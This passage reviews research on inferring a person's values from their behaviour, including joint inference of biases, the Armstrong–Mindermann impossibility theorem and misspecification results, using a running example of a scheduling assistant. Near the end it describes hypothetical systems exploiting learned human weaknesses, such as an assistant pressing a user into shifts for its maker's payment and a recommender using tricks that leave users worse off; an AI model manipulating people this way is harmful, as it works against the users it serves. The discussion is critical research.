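Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also interview people, but they record the results as written values and leave training for later. In their method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot asks people what an AI system should consider when answering a particular request. They tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

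The chatbot summarises each interview in a values card, which lists what the person would pay attention to when choosing in that situation. The researchers call these attentional policies. For the girl's request, they included whether the reply would help her make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and whether it would help her find people with more life experience. These give much more guidance than words like "freedom" or "tradition". The considerations on a card must also matter to the person for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check reflects something they value.

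Participants then look at pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. The moral graph collects these judgements to reconcile the values of many people. A similar method could be used with one person. Ana might have one card about being there when her father is lonely and another about being someone her colleagues can rely on, and she could say which should guide her on a Saturday when the ward is short-staffed. This would capture what she cares about and where it applies. But it would only rank the two cards, so the assistant still wouldn't know whether £300 would change her mind.

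Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process, but this doesn't show that the cards would predict their decisions or match what they would endorse after more thought.

### When to ask and when to show examples

In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared two kinds of question that a film recommendation system might ask. One kind asks about attributes, such as the kinds of film the person usually enjoys. The other offers examples, such as asking whether they would prefer *What We Do in the Shadows* or *Jojo Rabbit*. The researchers showed 328 people scripted conversations in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to definite, and asked which reply they preferred. People mostly chose questions about attributes when the wishes were vague, and examples when they were more definite. Only 21% thought that asking about attributes was effective in every situation,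 and 25% thought this about showing examples.

This shows which questions people like, but not which ones help a system learn more. The two kinds can also be used together. When annotators read existing conversations about films and marked which kind of question suited each moment, they chose a mixture of the two 47% of the time.

Blair and colleagues used the opposite order, showing clips first and discussing general features afterwards. Many of their participants began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and refined it as they saw more clips. The best order may depend on what people can already put into words. Most people can name the kinds of film they like without watching one, but they may not know what respect requires of a farm worker until they see a worker wander into a neighbour's orchard. Ana can say straight away that her father matters to her.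 To find out how much he matters when the ward is paying double, the assistant could show her two draft schedules for December and ask why she prefers one.

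## The case for modelling the person's psychology

Ana's assistant will make far more decisions for her than she has time to discuss. If 20 considerations affect her calendar, asking her to compare every pair would take 190 questions, and her answers may change with the circumstances. She may also be wrong about herself, sometimes in ways that psychologists can predict. A good model of how she decides could let the assistant learn her values from what she has already done and correct for errors she doesn't notice.

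A person's errors are also evidence. Giving in to a temptation shows what tempts them, and going out of their way to avoid it shows that they would rather not give in. To use this evidence, the assistant has to work out Ana's weaknesses and her values at the same time.

### Estimating values and biases together

In joint inference, a learner considers many combinations of values, beliefs and biases that a person might have, and calculates how likely each combination would be to produce the choices the person made. The probability of each combination then follows from Bayes' rule:

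P(values, beliefs, biases | choices) ∝ P(choices | values, beliefs, biases) × P(values, beliefs, biases)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is how plausible the combination was before the learner saw any choices.

Hyperbolic discounting, the bias towards whatever is close in time, shows how this works. In a common version, the present value of a delayed reward is:

value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

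Here k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day for Ana, and the ward offers her a bonus of either £50 in 10 days or £80 in 12 days. The £50 is worth 50/11 = 4.5 to her now and the £80 is worth 80/13 = 6.2, so she chooses the £80. On another occasion she can have £50 now or £80 in two days. These are worth 50 and 80/3 = 26.7, so she takes the £50. In both choices, waiting two more days brings £30 more.

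A learner that assumes Ana is consistent finds a contradiction. Her first choice implies that £80 is worth two more days of waiting, and her second implies that it isn't. The learner can't explain both choices by changing what the two sums are worth to her or by discounting every day of delay at the same rate, so it has to treat one choice as a slip. If slips are equally likely on both occasions, the probability of this pair of choices is at most 25%, however common slips are.

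A learner that models the bias can explain both choices with a single set of values. Even if it assumes that Ana slips one time in ten, the pair of choices has a probability of 81%. If the learner starts with even odds between the two explanations and the same pattern appears five times, the odds in favour of the bias rise to about 357 to 1.

The learner doesn't need to know k in advance. If the sums are worth their face value to Ana, any k above 0.3 per day explains both choices. If the learner knows that k is 1 but not what the sums are worth to her, it can infer from her choices that she values the larger sum between about 1.2 and 3 times as much as the smaller. The two estimates depend on each other, because if Ana were more impatient, she could value the larger sum more than three times as much and still take the smaller one immediately.

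An assistant with this model would probably take the £80 on her behalf in both cases, because it treats her impatience as a mistake. That is a normative assumption (one about what counts as a mistake or a value), and her two choices don't establish it. If her rent is due tonight, taking £50 now may be what she wants.

### Temptation and false belief

Earlier programs had allowed for false beliefs. Evans and colleagues introduced joint inference for people who have both false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their program estimates how much an imaginary diner values each restaurant, which restaurants the diner believes are open, how impatient the diner is, how random their choices are, and whether they foresee their own temptation.

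Two diners with the same tastes can make different choices if only one of them foresees temptation. Suppose Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth expects to be tempted, so she walks the long way round and reaches the café. Evans and colleagues would call Alice naive and Beth sophisticated.

The program infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, her lapse sets both a lower and an upper limit on how much she values the café. She must value it more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have resisted the doughnuts when she reached them.

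Ana might provide similar evidence by leaving her phone at home on some Saturdays. To a learner that models temptation, this suggests that she wants the day free and doesn't trust herself to refuse a shift, whereas a learner that doesn't can conclude only that she missed her manager's calls. If she is instead naive about temptation, she will wrongly predict that she will turn down next Saturday's shift, but she may still be right that she values the visits more. In that case, modelling her weakness would support what she says about her values over what her rota suggests.

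When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people about the diner who chose doughnuts more often than the café, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, close to the program's 59%. In another test, with no information about the diner's earlier meals, both people and the program rated a false belief or a simple preference for one shop as more likely than temptation. Temptation explains a single walk only if the values fall within a narrow range, so it takes more evidence to make it the best explanation. The diners were imaginary, however, so agreement with human observers doesn't show that the program would be right about a real person.

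### What mistakes reveal

Even if a person always knew the facts and never made mistakes, their choices might not show what they care about.

Suppose Ana's father sometimes sounds unwell on the phone, and she has to decide whether to leave work. If she always knew whether he was ill, she would leave exactly when he was, and we couldn't tell from her choices how she weighs a needless trip against leaving him ill and alone. Because she doesn't know, she has to trade one risk against the other. If she goes when she thinks the chance of illness is 20%, but stays when she thinks it is 10%, then she considers leaving him ill and alone between 4 and 9 times as bad as a needless trip.

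*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions of this kind and finds that the trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. Uncertainty can even make it possible to identify the exact preferences of someone who does not decide optimally. In Ana's case, though, the calculation depends on what she believed about her father's health, so the assistant would have to know or estimate that too.

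Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases can help in a similar way. They started from the Bellman equation, a standard planning formula in which a situation's value is the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. They changed one part of the formula at a time to model different kinds of irrational people. One picks actions partly at random, another overestimates their control over events, another exaggerates the chance of good outcomes, and others look only a few steps ahead.

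The researchers simulated these people in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. A program that knew the correct model of how each person made decisions watched them act and estimated which of 64 possible reward functions they had. For every kind of irrationality except one that changed how people perceive gains and losses, the program learned more at some strength of bias than it did from a perfectly rational person.

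A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who planned far ahead merged between two other cars whether they cared a lot or a little about speed, so their behaviour didn't show which. A short-sighted driver drove off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged normally if they cared less. There were four possible reward functions, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. After watching the driver who planned furthest ahead, the program typically gave the right reward function a probability of about 25%. After watching the most short-sighted driver, it typically gave the right one about 50%.

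Ana's choices could reveal her preferences in the same way. If she has an exam on Monday, a far-sighted Ana would refuse a Sunday shift whether she liked her colleagues' company a little or a lot. A short-sighted Ana might refuse only if she liked it a little, so accepting the shift would show that she likes it a lot. The assistant can infer this only if it knows how short-sighted she is.

### When the decision model is wrong

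Chan and colleagues also tested what happens when the program has the wrong model of how people decide. Programs usually assume that people choose the best option apart from random noise. When the program assumed this but the people had systematic biases, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess.

Ana's rota shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that a shift is worth 1 more or 1 less to her than a visit, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to treat her mistakes as noise. Each shift she works multiplies the odds that she prefers shifts by 2.7, and each visit divides them by 2.7. After 16 shifts and 4 visits, the odds are about 160,000 to 1. If she actually prefers the visits and gives in when her manager calls, the assistant has become almost certain of something false and would see little reason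 to ask her.

If the assistant allowed for pressure on the phone, it might stay close to even odds, because both explanations fit Ana's record. To tell them apart, it would need to know what she chooses without the pressure. If she had planned ten Saturdays a month in advance and set aside eight of them for her father, those ten choices would give odds of about 400 to 1 that she prefers the visits. This assumes that her plans are unbiased, but people planning a month ahead may overestimate how virtuous they will want to be.

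An imperfect decision model can still help. In many of the simulations, a program whose model had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that treated the person's errors as random noise. So did a program whose model had a different form of short-sightedness from the person's. However, Chan and colleagues say that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one requires a precise model.

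All of their subjects were simulated, partly because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an estimate against it. Researchers could ask people what their reward functions are, but these self-reports may contain errors too. Anyone who wants to know whether an assistant has understood Ana faces the same problem.

### Models trained on human choices

A learner could get its decision model from psychology, but psychological theories usually cover only one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people weigh risky gains and losses but not how they learn. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a single model designed to cover many tasks. Centaur is a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. In these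 experiments, more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices in tasks such as gambling, memory and planning.

Centaur takes as input the instructions and what a participant has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next response. The researchers tested it on participants who were not in its training data. It typically gave the person's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for existing psychological models, and it outperformed those models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison. It also outperformed them when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets, or added a third option to a task it was trained on with two.

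Centaur can also help researchers write decision models that people can understand. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. The researchers started with a simple rule in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the more reliable expert. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. People sometimes followed a reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings, so the researchers changed the rule to weigh both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability. The new rule fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

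Many cognitive scientists were unconvinced that Centaur is a model of the mind. Liu and Ding (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, 2026) took four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models did on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, which could include a tendency to repeat the previous response. It did better with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. But a model can evidently predict choices well without the information people needed to make them. Such a model might predict Ana's next shift from her last 16 without representing her father, her manager or her rent.

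*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the collection of experiments but objects that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, including some that no human would show, such as better memory for longer lists. Established theories of cognition rule such patterns out. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

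This criticism may not matter much for an assistant that only needs to predict what Ana will do. But it matters a great deal for joint inference, because the learner needs separate estimates of her values, beliefs and biases, and Centaur gives only the probability of her next response. The simple rule about expert ratings is more useful here, because we can see from it how much weight people give each expert and ask whether that weight is justified.

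Newer evidence suggests that Centaur learned more than the quirks of its training data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 208,000 participants. On tasks new to Centaur, its extra training still improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

In the same study, training a language model to follow instructions or reason step by step, as developers do for ordinary AI assistants, made it worse at predicting human choices. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, this loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. One possible reason is that training models to give correct answers erases the human errors they had picked up from text. A learner needs those errors for joint inference, so a model that is good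 at answering Ana's questions may still be bad at predicting her mistakes.

The researchers also told the models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available diagnoses and questionnaire results, but this made almost no difference to predictions about individuals. So these models may describe people in general without capturing what sets Ana apart. Digital twins are meant to capture those individual differences. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes them as models built from one person's own responses.

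### Predicting decisions about family and money

Most of the experiments behind Centaur are very unlike Ana's decisions about her Saturdays. In *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) studied decisions much closer to hers. They collected more than 100,000 real dilemmas, mostly from an advice forum on Reddit. The language model GPT-3.5 listed three benefits and three costs of each option. A second program then scored the options on 207 attributes that psychologists have linked to decisions, such as safety, money and tradition.

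To predict choices, the researchers used a long-established decision model, the weighted additive rule:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is how strongly an option has some attribute, and each w is how much that attribute matters to the person. Suppose a shift scores 3 on money and 0 on family, and a visit scores 0 on money and 2 on family. If Ana gives money a weight of 1 and family a weight of 2, the shift is worth 3 to her and the visit 4. The language model only describes the options, so anyone can inspect the part of the system that represents the person.

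In one study, each participant rated eight hypothetical dilemmas that set family closeness against financial prudence. With weights fitted to each person, the rule accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in that person's ratings. A version with randomly generated attributes accounted for 14%, because with only eight ratings, even meaningless attributes will fit some of them by chance. The real attributes added about 10 percentage points, and a repeat with dilemmas about marriage and money gave nearly the same result.

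The researchers also tried to predict how people would rate a dilemma from their ratings of other dilemmas with similar attributes. Those ratings explained 14% of the variation between people in the first study and 17% in the second, while age and gender explained less than 2%. An assistant that knew how Ana resolved one conflict between family and money could therefore predict somewhat better how she would resolve the next, though most of the variation would remain unexplained.

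In two further studies, participants wrote down their thoughts as they considered a dilemma, then marked each thought as a benefit or drawback of one of the options. The balance of these thoughts accounted for 42% of the variation in people's preferences in one study and 32% in the other. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that even a researcher who wants to model someone's decisions should find out what the person is thinking. The thoughts may have predicted preferences partly because people who already favoured an option listed more reasons for it. Bhatia and colleagues add that some influences on a decision may escape people's awareness or be hard to put into words.

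The weights in the rule put a number on how much each thing appears to count for a person, but they can predict the person's choices without recovering their values. The fitting procedure finds whichever weights best reproduce the ratings, including any mistakes behind them. A large weight on money could reflect Ana's values or her mistake about the rent. Even perfect predictions of her choices would not show which, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

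## Why a record of behaviour does not settle what someone values

Joint inference works only if the learner already has some assumption about how people go wrong. The assistant cannot replace that assumption by watching Ana for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without it, her behaviour would be compatible with any values, even if the assistant knew what she would do in every possible situation.

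### Four explanations of the same Saturdays

In their notation, p(R) = π means that the planner p turns the reward function R into the behaviour π. By the theorem, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Also, for any planner and any behaviour it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that behaviour. Watching Ana therefore doesn't rule out any values she might have, and it rules out only the few planners that can't produce her behaviour.

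The first part holds because a planner that ignores its input and always produces π will produce π from any reward function. The second part is true by definition, since a planner can produce a behaviour only if some reward function makes it do so.

A planner that ignores values is only one of the odd explanations that fit a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which they call degenerate, that fit any behaviour. Suppose Ana always works when her manager calls and always visits her father when nobody calls. The table applies the three degenerate explanations to her and adds the one her friends would probably give.

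| Explanation | Shift / visit worth, if the manager calls | Shift / visit worth, if nobody calls | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Works when called and visits otherwise, whatever she values |
| Perfectly rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the better option |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the worse option |
| Gives in to pressure | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | Picks the better option unless the manager calls |

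With 16 calls in 20 weeks, all four explanations predict 16 shifts and 4 visits, and they make the same predictions for every future Saturday. But what the assistant should do depends on which explanation is true. If Ana is perfectly rational, it should accept the shifts her manager calls about. If she is anti-rational, it should refuse those shifts and book her to work on the quiet Saturdays, when she would otherwise see her father. If she gives in to pressure, it should keep every Saturday free for him. If she is indifferent, nothing it does matters to her.

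Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. It also has a form in terms of probability. To work out how likely Ana's behaviour would be if she had certain values, a learner has to consider every planner she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over planners, and P(p) is how plausible each one was at the start. Watching Ana does not supply those starting probabilities. The program by Evans and colleagues could infer a diner's tastes because its designers considered only diners who pursue what they value, apart from a few specified weaknesses. That gave an anti-rational diner a probability of zero. This assumption was normative, though hardly controversial.

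### How badly the assistant could do

An assistant that can't tell what Ana values might still hope to limit the damage. Regret, in this setting, is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one available, judged by the person's true values. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about machines whose reward signal might be corrupted in any way at all. Whatever policy π the assistant follows, there is a reward function for which

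regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest regret possible

where the largest regret possible is the worst that any policy could do under any reward function.

A single Saturday shows where the half comes from. Suppose a shift and a visit can each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ana. The largest possible regret is 2, from booking a shift worth −1 when a visit would have been worth 1. If the assistant books the shift with probability q, its average regret is 2q when the shift is worth −1 and the visit 1, and 2(1 − q) when those values are reversed. At least one of these is 1 or more, whatever q is. The assistant can do no better than toss a coin, which limits its average regret to 1, half the maximum.

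This bound describes the worst case. Anyone who thinks Ana is very unlikely to be anti-rational will expect much less regret, but they would be relying on a view about people that they did not get from her rota.

### Why simpler explanations are no help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The degenerate explanations look contrived, so we might expect this principle to rule them out.

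Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose someone finds a short, accurate theory of Ana that includes her love for her father, her need for money and her weakness for phone calls. A degenerate explanation can contain that whole theory, use it to generate her behaviour, and add one short line stating that she values nothing. This makes it barely longer than the theory itself. The rational and anti-rational explanations can be built the same way, so all three are always within a small margin of the simplest explanation available.

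If a planner and reward function fit Ana's behaviour, we can also change the sign of the reward function and have the planner change it back before using it. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as long, but it gives her the opposite values.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results, assuming that short programs in the chosen programming language can express the few operations involved. Some condition on the language is necessary, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. They also sketch a proof that the razor would still fail if it counted a program's running time as well as its length.

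They also conjecture, on informal grounds, that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so that the razor favours the wrong answer. A full account of someone's biases includes many details, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to read values off behaviour without finding one.

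A learner that applies the razor strictly halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of length. If the conjecture is right and the true explanation is, say, 20 bits longer than a degenerate one, it would start out about a million times less probable. No later observation could close the gap, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Even if the informal argument fails and the true explanation is as short as the degenerate ones, the razor would not separate them, and Ana's values would still tie with their opposites.

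### Why watching for longer does not help

More evidence does remove some ambiguities. If the assistant knew that Ana was perfectly rational, it could vary the pay, the hours and her colleagues until it knew how she ranked her options. It still couldn't tell whether she cared twice as much about everything, but that wouldn't affect what it should do. When it doesn't know how rational she is, every explanation can accommodate each new choice. If she turns down a shift that pays £200, for example, one explanation is that she is anti-rational and turned it down because she badly wanted the money.

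The theorem does not rule out learning someone's values from evidence about how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who matches a bet from Bob, an opponent who has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and match the bet because the odds favour her. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and match it because his confidence suggests that he has the better cards. These motives give her exactly opposite values for winning the hand. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's confidence, and so learn her motive.

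They would also need to know which part of the reasoning represented the cards and which represented Bob. Someone can label the parts of a computer program, but working out what each part of a brain represents is an unsolved problem. In practice we would watch how the woman played when she already knew Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would interpret those games using many assumptions we already held about people.

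### Talking is also behaviour

Asking Ana would not settle what she values either. The theorem applies to a transcript of her answers as much as to a rota, because a policy covers everything she would do in every situation, including what she would say if the assistant asked about her father. The indifferent Ana would say that he matters more to her than money without valuing either, and the anti-rational Ana would say it because it serves her values worst.

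Dialogue avoids this problem only by assuming that people's sincere statements about what they value usually mean what they appear to mean. In some ways this is safer than an assumption about bias. It is a single assumption that covers anything Ana can talk about, whereas a model of her biases needs one assumption about temptation, another about overconfidence, and a strength for each. It is also hard to see how the assumption about statements could be false in general. If people regularly said "matters more" about whatever mattered less to them, the phrase would come to mean "matters less".

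It has weaknesses too. "Usually" allows for exceptions, and deciding which of Ana's statements are exceptions means judging when she is mistaken, just as with her Saturdays. Simple answers also need interpretation. Knox and colleagues note that a learner that adds up rewards can favour a bad decision that happened to turn out well, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or its result, and that training or question design can influence which one they judge. Suppose the assistant turns down a shift before finding anyone to cover it, and a colleague steps in at the last minute. If Ana gives the week a high rating, she may be approving the gamble or only the free Saturday.

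So the assumption of sincerity is safest for learning which things Ana cares about and whether she is for or against them. It helps much less in learning how much she cares or why she acted as she did. Models of bias also make an assumption of this kind, that people mostly pursue what they value, and it rules out the anti-rational Ana.

### How people manage to read one another

Ana's friends would immediately dismiss three of the four explanations in the table. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes the ability to understand the hidden mental states behind other people's behaviour as one of the most remarkable human capacities. If the theorem is true, it may seem puzzling that people have this ability.

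Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as well. People can interpret one another's behaviour, and often agree on the interpretation, because they share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The examples in Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, include the assumptions that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter more than tastes. Such assumptions seem too obvious to state, and programmers may build them into a system without noticing, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors in its data. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that anyone could write out a complete list.

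This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that values are unknowable. An assistant could in principle use the same assumptions as Ana's friends, and a language model has presumably learned many of them from human writing. But observers can agree and still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. One observer might see Ana's 16 shifts as weakness towards a pushy manager, and another as loyalty to the ward. An assistant that has learned from both would still have to choose between these explanations.

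Current systems make the same kind of assumption more explicitly. *MindZero* (2026) formalises the inference of a user's beliefs and goals as a Bayesian calculation over everything the user has done so far. A method of this kind calculates how likely an action is by planning forward from hypothesised beliefs and goals. The planning step is a decision model, which someone has to supply or train.

### Learning biases where the goal is known

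Perhaps the assistant could learn Ana's biases from situations in which everyone knows what she wants. If she is playing a board game to win, her bad moves show how she plans, and the assistant could use that to interpret what she does on Saturdays. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea in simulation.

They illustrate the danger of assuming the wrong bias with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that accounts only for impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

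The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small mazes in which some squares were worth reaching and others worth avoiding. Some of these people were impatient, some misjudged risks, and some also acted partly at random. A neural network first used 7,000 examples that included what each square was worth to learn how a person planned. It then inferred what the squares were worth in 1,000 new examples. The researchers scored each inference by how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on it.

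The network collected 89.5% of the available reward, averaged over all 12 kinds of people. The same kind of network collected 67.0% when people were assumed to be perfectly rational and 79.7% when they were assumed to be rational with random noise. However, a network plans imprecisely. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact model of rational planning collected 98.1% and the learned model 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

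They also tried doing without known goals. One version started by assuming that people are close to rational, then adjusted both its planner and its estimate of their values to fit what they did. It did almost as well, at about 86%. When the researchers removed the starting assumption, the score fell to 2.6%, yet predictions of behaviour improved. For the perfectly rational person, the version without the assumption predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, against 64% for the version with it. Its combination of planner and values matched what the person did but was almost useless for working out what the person wanted, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

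Knowing Ana's goal in a board game would help only if she plans in much the same way at work. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different habits of thought for different tasks. A mistake she makes in the game may not show how she responds to her manager. The method is also circular, because someone must already know that she is playing to win. If she is letting her nephew beat her, the assistant will learn the wrong biases.

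### Whether small errors in the decision model matter

No decision model of Ana will be perfect, but a nearly correct one would be good enough for most purposes if it gave nearly correct values. Mathematical results on whether it would are mixed.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. A learner that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee against any error. One that assumes random mistakes will identify the right course of action even if it is wrong about how often mistakes occur, as long as the person chooses the best option more often than any other. Ana may not meet this condition. If she values visits more but works whenever her manager calls, she usually picks the worse option in the situation that arises most often.

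Under any of the standard models, an error in the discount rate, which measures a person's impatience, can make the inferred values wrong. Skalse and Abate first checked only whether the inferred values were exactly right, and presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct values. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error and found no such guarantee. On their scale from 0 to 1, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Any mistake in the discount rate, however small, can produce an error as large as 0.5 in the inferred values, which they consider very large. The same is true of mistakes about what a person's actions lead to.

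Suppose, for example, that Ana turns down a training course, and the assistant believes that she values things next month at 90% of their worth now. The assistant could explain her refusal by supposing that the course would cost her 901 now and bring her 1,000 next month, because 0.90 × 1,000 − 901 = −1. But if her true rate is 91%, those same values make the course worth 0.91 × 1,000 − 901 = +9 to her. The assistant would then have attributed values to Ana that favour taking a course she had good reason to refuse. The same thing could happen with a true rate closer to 90% if the costs and benefits were larger and almost cancelled out.

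Few people would find costs and benefits of that size plausible for a training course, which suggests restricting the reward functions a learner considers. Skalse and Abate say this might avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function. They also point out that their measure of error is strict, and that a definition based on probabilities might allow weaker guarantees.

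Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny bias can lead to a huge error in the inferred values. But to construct this case, they had to place the bias at exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe, which they think is unlikely in practice. Under a further assumption, they prove that the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the decision model. Halving the error in the model then halves this limit, so better psychology would reliably help in inferring values.

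The assumption is, roughly, that as a person values something more, an option that has become less attractive to them never becomes more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this assumption fails. But in their experiments, which included a video game played by real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred values.

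Skalse and Abate object that nobody knows whether the assumption usually holds. They also object that the error measure is misleading, because two sets of values can be close on it and still recommend opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they assume only one set of values fits the data once the learner has the right decision model, and that they treat the choice between rival sets as a separate problem.

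The two groups ask somewhat different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether a learner can be sure of avoiding a large error whatever a person values, and find that it can't. Hong and colleagues ask whether better models tend to give better inferences, and they seem to. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, too, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still helped. We can therefore reasonably expect a better account of how Ana decides to improve the assistant's guesses, but the assistant can't tell from her behaviour alone whether it has made one of the large errors.

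### The danger of learning weaknesses first

Even an accurate model of someone's biases can be used against them. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system should learn people's values before it learns their irrationalities. A system that has learned only what Ana values has to offer her something she wants to get her cooperation, while one that has learned only her weaknesses can get it without giving her anything. If the ward paid the assistant's maker for every shift the assistant filled, an assistant that had learned that Ana gives in on Saturday mornings could ask her to take shifts then.

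They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video appeals to the user's preferences, through its story for example, and to their irrationalities, through tricks such as cliff-hangers. The chance that the user finishes it is

exp(−a − b)

where a measures how badly the video fits their preferences, and b how badly its tricks fit their weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100a to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. Tricks make a video harder to stop watching but add nothing to its value.

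Suppose a service can recommend one of two videos to a user. The first fits the user's preferences well but lacks tricks that work on them (a = 0.05, b = 0.7). They have a 47% chance of finishing it, and it is worth 5 to them. The second has a = 0.15 and b = 0.1. They have a 78% chance of finishing it, but it is worth −5 to them. If the service maximises completed views, it will recommend the second.

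Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users. A service that had full information about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off, by about 2.4 a day on average. One that always chose the video users would like best got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3. A service that started with information about people's weaknesses did more harm at first than one that started with information about their preferences, although both got the same number of views. As these two services learned from what users watched, they came to behave like the one with full information.

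These results follow fairly directly from how the researchers set up the model, in which tricks have no value and the service aims only for views. An assistant that aimed at what Ana values would have no reason to exploit her. Gorman and Armstrong answer that a system under development doesn't yet have the right aims, and could already be skilled at influencing people by the time it acquires them. They conclude that a system does better to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. That counts against joint inference, which learns biases and values together. However, they don't explain how to learn values directly, and they regard people's stated preferences as an inadequate guide too.

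### Engagement and what people say they want

Online platforms already infer, on a very large scale, what people want from their behaviour. According to Gorman and Armstrong, Netflix once relied on customers' DVD ratings, but found it more useful for its business to look at engagement, and later at whether customers kept subscribing. Engagement means what users do with the material, such as clicking, watching or replying. A platform that treats engagement as a measure of what people value assumes that they choose what they want.

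In *The inversion problem* (2024), which *Behavior Latticing* (2026) cites, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms should infer people's mental states and not just predict their behaviour. This matters because people can click on something for reasons other than liking it. Gorman and Armstrong describe a field experiment in which people clicked because they were having trouble finding what they were looking for, which the researchers called negative engagement. A system designed to increase clicks would make that trouble worse. Platforms can also influence the behaviour they learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from the sales that they really like the products.

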